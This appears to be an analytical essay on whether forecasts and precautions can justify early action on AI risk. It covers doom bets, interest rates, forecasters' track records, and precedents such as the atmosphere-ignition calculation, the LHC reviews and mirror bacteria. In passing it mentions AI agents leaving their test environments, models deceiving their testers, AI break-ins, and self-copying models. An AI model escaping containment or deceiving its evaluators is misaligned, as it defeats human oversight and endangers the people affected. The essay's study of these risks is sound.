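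In a prediction market on human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect on "yes". A trader who was sure that AI would kill everyone by 2030 could profit from a "yes" share only by reselling it before then at a higher price. This pushes the price towards zero, however likely people think extinction is.

Waiting for the payout distorts the price in the other direction. If a savings account pays 4 per cent a year, even a trader certain of survival should pay no more than about 85 cents (1/1.04⁴) at the end of 2026 for a "no" share in a market on extinction by the end of 2030, unless the market pays interest. The price could then imply a 15 per cent chance of extinction even if no trader expected it. Critics and advocates therefore can't cite the price as proof of safety or danger.

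### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist who wins a bet on the end of the world can't collect afterwards, but the bet can still work if they get the money in advance. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms of one such bet. Bryan Caplan, an economist who considers the fear of AI fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

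Suppose Yudkowsky gives the world a probability *p* of ending by then. If he values a dollar in 2030 as much as one in 2017, he comes out ahead on average when 200 × (1 − *p*) is less than 100, so he breaks even at 50 per cent. If he prefers money sooner and discounts later dollars by a rate *r* each year for 13 years, then

break-even probability = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, Yudkowsky breaks even if his probability that the world will end is about 35 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent he breaks even if it is about zero. Caplan also regarded the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent, because at that rate he could double his money without betting. A pessimist who could borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead, since he wouldn't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky's acceptance is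 therefore weak evidence of his probability. He also said that he was trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a newer and more informative bet. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Because Colburn must repay double in less than four years, the implied real interest rate is at least 19 per cent a year. Even with a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, he would need to put the chance of doom by 2030 at nearly 40 per cent to break even.

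Caplan adds that people who believe in AI doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a good challenge to anyone who is almost certain of doom within a few years. But someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would expect to repay $450 on average for Colburn's $250, and should refuse those terms. They could still consistently want society to prepare early.

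Other bets are on events that people could survive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that Karnofsky wins, for $5,000, if Caplan judges that the world economy has changed dramatically by the end of 2044. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a larger one. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20 per cent (60/300), assuming they value the winnings as much in a boom as they do today. A win for his side would support the arrival premise but would not show that AI was dangerous.

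### Interest rates as an indirect signal

Long-term interest rates also reflect what investors expect, and an investor can profit from predicting them while everyone is still alive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either safe or dangerous AI should push rates up. If people expect to be much richer, an extra dollar later is worth less to them, so they want to borrow now. If they expect to die, they have less reason to save. In a simple textbook version,

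real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *x* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth in consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *ρ* at 1 per cent, *γ* at 1, growth at 2 per cent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent if people expect growth of 10 per cent, and to 8 per cent if they expect normal growth but a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction.

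Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote a post that preceded the paper. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. If the first explanation is right, the arrival premise is weaker. Interest rates can't test the control premise, because expecting either good or bad AI would raise them.

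The signal also depends on how people expect AI to change their lives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI made today's goods abundant, people would have less reason to save. If it created new things worth waiting for, such as a treatment that adds decades of life, they might save more, and rates could fall. People who fear doom may also keep saving, because their savings matter only if they survive.

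Other economists think the effect should be even stronger. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which richer households will control more of the AI labour, so households compete to build up wealth before it arrives. In the model, that competition alone raises one-year rates to 10 to 16 per cent. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) predicts that beliefs about AI will also affect assets with no direct connection to it, such as US Treasury bonds.

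Low interest rates are some evidence against imminent transformative AI, but only to the extent that bond traders have considered the possibility. An advocate who thinks investors have overlooked it should say when they will notice. If they notice only a few months before dangerous AI arrives, rates will rise too late to be a useful warning.

### The record so far

The XPT had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved by the 2025 assessment. On four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times too high. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally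 accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

Later forecasts of AI progress erred in both directions. The table includes forecasts from the institute's panel of AI experts, from a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, and from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
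|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 | At least 33% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI Digest survey | $16 billion in yearly revenue for three AI companies by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey | 88% on a software benchmark by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on the same benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

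The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cited the first result as evidence that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its panel had not expected a score of 33 per cent until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to the total. This makes the jump look smaller, but the panel was still wrong about the score.

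The second result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), supports the same conclusion, because the best model had nearly reached the forecast with seven months left. The same panel expected AGI by 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it comes before 2100.

The 421 people in the AI Digest survey forecast benchmark results well, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Three-quarters of them put more than a 10 per cent chance on extremely bad outcomes from machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

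*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. If progress continued at that rate, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group graded its own work, and its choices affected the results. Progress in coding time horizons was at 66 per cent of the predicted pace on the graph the group first published, but at 104 per cent after it corrected an error in the graph.

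By that summer, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. The group also admitted that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects and far fewer Americans than predicted named AI as a major concern. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had expected slower progress, nevertheless found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality a year later.

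*AI 2027* also changed what its forecasts mean. They now describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date will no longer count against them if governments or companies slow it down. This is sensible for comparing policies but makes the forecasts harder to score. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) has a useful remedy for disputes about scoring. It grades the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

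At the start of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that the first general AI system would arrive around 2031. By February 2026 the median had moved to 2033, and by July it was October 2032. A median date can move later without a prediction having failed, although critics sometimes treat a later date as a failure. If people think general AI has the same chance of arriving each year, their median date moves a year later for every year it doesn't arrive. This alone could explain about half of the move to 2033.

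Two people who both worry about AI also disagreed about the olympiad. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress than Yudkowsky does, put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16. The result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of at least two. This supports his view of the pace of progress, but it doesn't favour people who worry about AI over people who don't.

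### Can anyone justify a probability of doom?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scored forecasts of milestones can show a forecaster's skill, but they deny that any existing estimate of extinction risk is reliable enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but there is no suitable set of events (a "reference class") for extinction from AI. Another is to calculate the risk from a validated theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory covers technology and politics, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts' estimates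 of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 per cent.

A forecaster with a good record could still ask to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record on ordinary events says little about rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score better under the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which has a heavier penalty for confident mistakes.

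Those numbers assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. That is still a lot, but it means that skill at forecasting rare events can be measured in principle. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is working on better methods for low-probability forecasts. It is harder to establish whether someone who is good at forecasting rare floods and coups would also be good at forecasting extinction.

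Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that people who fear AI are more likely to join the field, and that an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the top of their range because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong. The first point is plausible, but the second is weaker, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million should say about 0.5 per cent. Almost all of that average comes from the higher possibility, but the average is still the person's honest probability.

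A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words like "negligible" only hide the probability. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, while many commentators were still doubtful. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of numerical forecasts helping with an unusual event, although invasions have precedents and the outcome was known within weeks.

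The same reply describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the AI risk at one in a million and sees a 1 per cent chance of an AI cyberattack that would raise that estimate to one in a thousand. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. This supports writing probabilities down, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

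In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments already regulate risks they cannot quantify precisely, such as pandemics. When a technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But deciding that a risk is nontrivial requires at least a rough estimate of its probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute such estimates. They still want governments to act, but favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked them why a policy shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

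Tokson also suggests splitting the risk into parts that history offers some help in estimating, such as humans building highly capable AI, humans failing to align it, and a less capable species going extinct, and then multiplying their probabilities. This shows which part each new piece of evidence affects, but it does not remove the disagreement, because if each of three probabilities could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, their product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 per cent.

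### Answers that depend on the wording

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than anything the respondent knows. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5 per cent. When the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

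Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better than people was 2047, but for machines that could do every occupation it was 2116. Tokson relies on a survey in which a majority of experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers did so, depending on the wording, so not every version of the question produced a majority.

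Researchers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which *Introducing LEAP* first presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is 99 per cent sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who is barely sure. The institute corrected the claim after critics complained.

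### From capabilities to catastrophe

Advocates who predicted AI's progress well sometimes suggest that people should therefore trust their warnings. The XPT, the best available check on this, found no significant correlation between accuracy on near-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Only 38 questions had answers, so it may have missed a weak correlation, but nobody can yet say whether better forecasters are more or less worried.

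A good record on capabilities settles little of the disagreement about catastrophe. Suppose an advocate gives dangerously capable AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A sceptic gives 20 per cent and 1 per cent. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are then 40 per cent and 0.2 per cent. If the advocate's record persuades the sceptic to accept the 80 per cent figure for arrival, the sceptic's overall estimate rises fourfold, to 0.8 per cent. Nearly all of the gap remains, because it comes from the control premise.

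Forecasters' accuracy about capabilities should count for more in deciding when to start preparing. A sceptic who now expects powerful AI ten years earlier has less time for safeguards that are slow to build, and may start on the cheap ones even if they put the risk at 0.8 per cent. Forecasters who were repeatedly surprised by benchmark results, as many superforecasters were, should also be less confident that there is plenty of time.

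To earn credibility on the control premise, people would have to forecast how AI systems will behave. The AI Digest survey partly tested this by asking about OpenAI's risk levels. The median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that a model would reach High for chemical, biological and similar weapons in 2025, and one did. But that level measures what a model could help someone do, not whether it would disobey. Ajeya Cotra ranked third of the 421 participants, yet the Hugging Face attack surprised her. Correct forecasts of how often agents leave their test environments, or how often new safeguards stop them, would be better evidence about control than correct forecasts of benchmark scores.

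## Precautions against catastrophes nobody has observed

Scientists and governments have guarded against several disasters that nobody had seen. Advocates of early preparation cite such cases to show that acting on a warning can be reasonable before there is direct evidence for it. In most of these cases, people also had a way to learn that the danger was absent, and could then stop taking precautions.

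### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project, and the two concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure. But by July 1945, when the United States tested the first bomb, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists relied on estimates by Hans Bethe, who thought a chain reaction very unlikely.

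Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a classified report the next year. A reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. Because they had no measurements, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched and that every fusion released as much energy as the most energetic reaction could. Even under these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have made enough air that hot.

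The physicists may also have had a rule for when to stop. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a 1959 magazine article, reported that he would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats his reason, that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton was recalling events from 17 years earlier, and others remembered less alarm. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

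In the 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979 two American physicists calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. It would also require a bomb that released 20 million megatons, compared with 50 megatons for the largest ever tested.

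### The collider and the chance of a mistake

Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, some people feared that the collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. CERN commissioned a safety review in 2003 and another in 2008.

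*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) with cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. Since it formed, the Earth has survived more than 3 × 10²² hits from cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy, as many collisions as about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes would produce.

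The comparison with cosmic rays has a gap, because the particles they make keep moving at high speed, while some made in the collider could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. Ellis and colleagues answered that electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would still have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and neutral ones inside very dense stars such as white dwarfs. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Astronomers could therefore test the fear before anyone ran the experiment.

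*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, notes that the 2003 review had relied on a different argument, that any black hole would evaporate. Physicists broadly agree that black holes evaporate, but no experiment had directly detected it. By Lakatos's standard the change was a good repair, since the new argument made a prediction about stars that people could check. It was less reassuring that four of the 2008 review's five authors worked at CERN.

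A safety argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk on the assumption that the calculation is right. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader should put the total risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A second, independent argument or a check of the first would help the reader more than a more precise calculation.

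A one in a thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make such mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. An American collider ran for five years on a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival as evidence without accounting for the fact that only survivors could observe it. The experts had missed this flaw, though correcting it did not make the collider look dangerous.

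*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's 2008 review, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ of a black-hole disaster. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, that number is not a sound estimate of the overall risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it is vastly greater.

One objection is that this formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. People have described ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the risks there don't cancel as neatly. But delaying AI could also be dangerous, for example by delaying a defence against a pandemic, and an advocate who uses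 the formula has to count such dangers too.

The formula also lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose someone thinks the argument for AI doom, if sound, implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they allow a 30 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is, their overall estimate should be about 71 per cent. That is still very high, but it is short of the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares' title.

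After applying the formula to the LHC, Ord and colleagues wanted a further review by people from several disciplines, but they did not ask CERN to abandon the machine. They also recommended that in future one team of experts assess a risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper about the American collider, also recommended a team of devil's advocates. Both proposals would cost very little compared with a collider.

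### Lunar germs and asteroid orbits

When Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA isolated the crew in case they had brought back microbes that could infect people, animals or crops. Most scientists expected the Moon to be sterile because it has no breathable air and no liquid water on its surface. But nobody had examined a sample, and a 1964 US National Academy of Sciences conference had recommended quarantine.

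The Apollo 11 astronauts stayed in isolation until three weeks after they left the lunar surface, while technicians in a specially built laboratory in Houston exposed mice, quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar material. No astronaut, animal or plant fell ill from an alien microbe. NASA also isolated the crews of Apollo 12 and 14, again found nothing, and dropped the quarantine in 1971, before the next landing. Three healthy crews couldn't rule out a disease that takes years to appear, but they made a fast-spreading one, the kind a three-week quarantine could have caught, much less likely.

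The lunar quarantine probably would not have worked if it had been needed. Recovery swimmers opened the Apollo 11 capsule's hatch at sea, which exposed the air and the ocean to whatever was inside. Anyone who cites the quarantine as a model for AI should also mention the open hatch, because it shows that people can go to some trouble over a precaution and still leave out the step that matters.

People at least know that an asteroid disaster can happen. An impact 66 million years ago very probably wiped out the dinosaurs, and smaller objects strike the Earth regularly, although nobody has witnessed one kill millions of people. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of a large impact is about one in a billion a year, and note that governments still spend large sums studying the danger. In 1998 the US Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more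 than a kilometre wide. NASA reached that target around 2011, and none of the asteroids it found is known to be on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The search alone therefore removed most of the risk from objects of that size.

A warning about a particular asteroid can be refuted within weeks. Early in 2025 astronomers said that the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was large enough to devastate a city, might hit the Earth in 2032. Their estimate of the chance rose to about 3 per cent on 18 February and fell below 0.01 per cent within a week. It rose at first because better measurements narrowed the range of possible paths while the Earth was still inside it, so the Earth took up a larger share of the range. Further measurements then narrowed the range until it excluded the Earth. An astronomer who says 3 per cent expects about 97 such warnings in every hundred to disappear like this and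 about three to become near certainties. Astronomers thus follow the rule on expected evidence in public, which AI forecasters rarely manage to do.

NASA also tested a way to deflect an asteroid before it knew of one that needed deflecting. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid moon that posed no threat. NASA had said in advance that the test would succeed if it changed the moon's orbital period by at least 73 seconds. The impact changed it by about 32 minutes. DART took roughly five years from preliminary design to impact. If astronomers found a dangerous asteroid two years before it was due to hit, a mission that took as long as DART would arrive too late. This is the early-preparation argument (*W* < *L*), and hardly anyone disputes it for asteroids.

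### An organism nobody has built

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" components and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, so it will exist only if somebody makes it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned against making one.

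Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They had some experimental evidence for parts of this argument. Mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that normally alert the immune system, and they do not reliably provoke antibodies. Many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions should be able to too.

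Nobody has tested the whole claim, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The scientists thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues still called mirror life hypothetical in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. Michael Kay, one of the 38, said "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk (quoted in IFLScience, *What Are Mirror Bacteria and Are They a Threat to Humanity*).

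Mirror bacteria are the closest of the five cases to AI. They do not exist yet, the most direct test of the warning would be to build them, and those giving the warning say "cannot rule out" where critics would like a measured probability. Those giving the warning also doubt that containment would hold. A scientist could engineer the bacteria to need a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose.

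The warning is more credible than an outsider might expect, for two reasons. Most of the 38 scientists were sceptical at first, and some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves were arguing against their own research plans. The scientists also said what would change their minds, proposing a ban that applies "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. Researchers could gather some of that evidence without building anything dangerous, by studying how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules. A strong, reliable reaction would undermine a central part of the warning. Adamala and colleagues don't say how strong it would have to be, so people may later disagree about what counts as compelling.

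### Validated physics and disputed theory

Critics of the comparison with AI say these cases had better foundations. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about asteroids. The bomb physicists also had validated equations they could put numbers into. Nobody has an equation that predicts what goals a highly capable AI will have, and people do not even agree on what intelligence is, so the argument for catastrophe relies heavily on analogy and intuition.

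This is right about asteroids, and advocates should not rely on that case to defend the control premise. The bomb is a more complicated example because the physicists lacked the measurement they most needed. However, they could use theory to work out how bad the missing number could be, then assume the worst value and still show that the air would not burn. No theory of AI provides a similar upper limit, for instance on how much damage a misaligned model could do before anyone stopped it. The bomb case is therefore a good reason to do the analysis, but it is little help in deciding what to do when the analysis can't give an answer.

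The objection overlooks that in both the bomb and the collider cases, physicists used validated physics to show that the catastrophe would *not* happen. When Teller raised the possibility that the atmosphere would ignite, he had no validated theory that it would, only a possible mechanism and a rough calculation in which Bethe found unjustified assumptions. That was enough to make checking worthwhile. If a warning needed a validated theory before anyone investigated it, his colleagues should have ignored him. The lack of such a theory for AI counts against people who are nearly certain of doom, but it also means critics can't offer the kind of reassurance that Teller's report gave.

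*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the difference "one of degree". Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and the paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but the engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, so their evidence was more like the AI break-ins of 2026 than like an argument about superintelligence. The paper also says that AI does not raise the problem of tiny probabilities, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This won't persuade anyone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, doubts that those numbers mean much.

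Mirror bacteria are the hardest case for the critics. No validated theory predicts how a mirror organism would spread through the world's ecosystems, and there is no record of past outbreaks, yet many leading biologists want to ban creating one. A critic who accepts their advice can't also hold that argument alone never justifies a ban. The critic can still say that the biologists' argument is better, since most of its steps concern known molecules that laboratories can test now. Some steps in the case for AI catastrophe can also be tested now, such as whether models deceive their testers, but nobody can yet test others, such as how a system that far surpasses human abilities would treat people.

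### What the precautions cost

| Precaution | Approximate cost | What it stopped people doing | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere calculation | A few physicists' time, and later an accelerator | Nothing | Energy losses above gains, then measurements |
| LHC reviews | A small panel's time | Nothing | The survival of dense stars |
| Lunar quarantine | A laboratory costing in the region of $10 million | Free contact with crews and samples for weeks | Three missions with no sign of infection |
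| Asteroid surveys and DART | Over $100 million a year recently; about $325 million for DART | Nothing | Finding the remaining asteroids and tracking their orbits |
| Proposed ban on mirror bacteria | A long-term research goal of a few laboratories | Building the bacteria or complete sets of their parts | Compelling evidence of safety |

Most of these precautions consisted of looking, calculating or rehearsing, and restricted almost nobody. The proposed ban on mirror bacteria is the exception, but it is narrow. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making mirror proteins for medicines and want most research on synthetic cells to continue. They argue that other methods could provide the few benefits mirror bacteria might bring. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the work as a minor subfield with little funding, so giving it up would be a small loss.

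In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist goes further and argues for stopping research well short of the dangerous step, so that no criminal or hostile group could finish the work. He accepts that this might rule out useful applications, though it would not restrict the rest of biology.

A general halt to AI development would differ from the precautions in the table because the systems that might become dangerous are improved versions of the ones people already use. That makes it much harder to forbid the dangerous systems and keep the benefits. The closest equivalents to the precautions in the table would be better tests of dangerous abilities, monitoring of AI agents inside companies, and independent teams paid to find flaws in a developer's safety argument. A ban on deliberately training a model to copy itself across other people's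 computers would resemble the ban on mirror bacteria, since few people would want such a model.

Advocates of a halt can answer that the earlier precautions required little sacrifice because the answers were reassuring. If the calculation had confirmed Teller's fear, and Compton had kept to the rule Buck reported, the United States would have given up the atomic bomb during a world war. This shows that an inquiry that takes little effort can lead to a decision that requires a great sacrifice. But Compton's rule required a calculation, using physics that his colleagues accepted, to put the danger above three in a million. The advocates have no calculation about AI that their opponents accept in the same way, so the precedent favours carrying out the inquiry before imposing the halt.

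## Where the argument for restrictions stops

A halt to AI development would cost far more than tracking asteroids or isolating astronauts, and critics say that advocates of early preparation have no principled way to stop short of one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want unusual government powers over AI where they would draw the line. Would they restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, require approval for every new release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries? Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if these people can't say, their demands will probably keep growing as AI improves.

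Critics worry about the following argument. AI might cause human extinction, which would be an immense loss, perhaps an unlimited one if it includes everyone who would otherwise have been born later. So even a tiny chance of preventing it is worth more than any ordinary sacrifice. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this to the wager of the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who held that believing in God is rational however unlikely God is, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the conclusion is drastic even without infinities, since a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would seem to justify stopping AI development.

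### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns a puzzle that Yudkowsky had named two years earlier into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with more money the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back ten times the wallet's contents. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal replies that he finds this promise much harder to believe. His reply is a good one, because raising an offer doesn't help if its probability falls faster than its value grows.

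The mugger then claims to have magic powers and to be able to give Pascal any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). The expected gain is

10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

for the price of one. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

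Pascal loses his wallet because he puts no limit on how good an outcome can be. If he thought nothing could be better than a trillion happy days, he would value the offer at no more than a ten-thousandth of a happy day. Others would ignore probabilities below some tiny threshold, or point out that somebody else might, for all Pascal knows, give him an equally vast reward for keeping the wallet.

Most advocates of early preparation don't argue like the mugger. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, tens of trillions of times higher than Pascal's figure. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* reports the argument that working on such risks is no more a mugging than voting is, since a single vote also has a tiny chance of deciding an election. The comparison is fair about the size of the probabilities, but people can use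 past elections to estimate the value of a vote, and they have no such record for AI.

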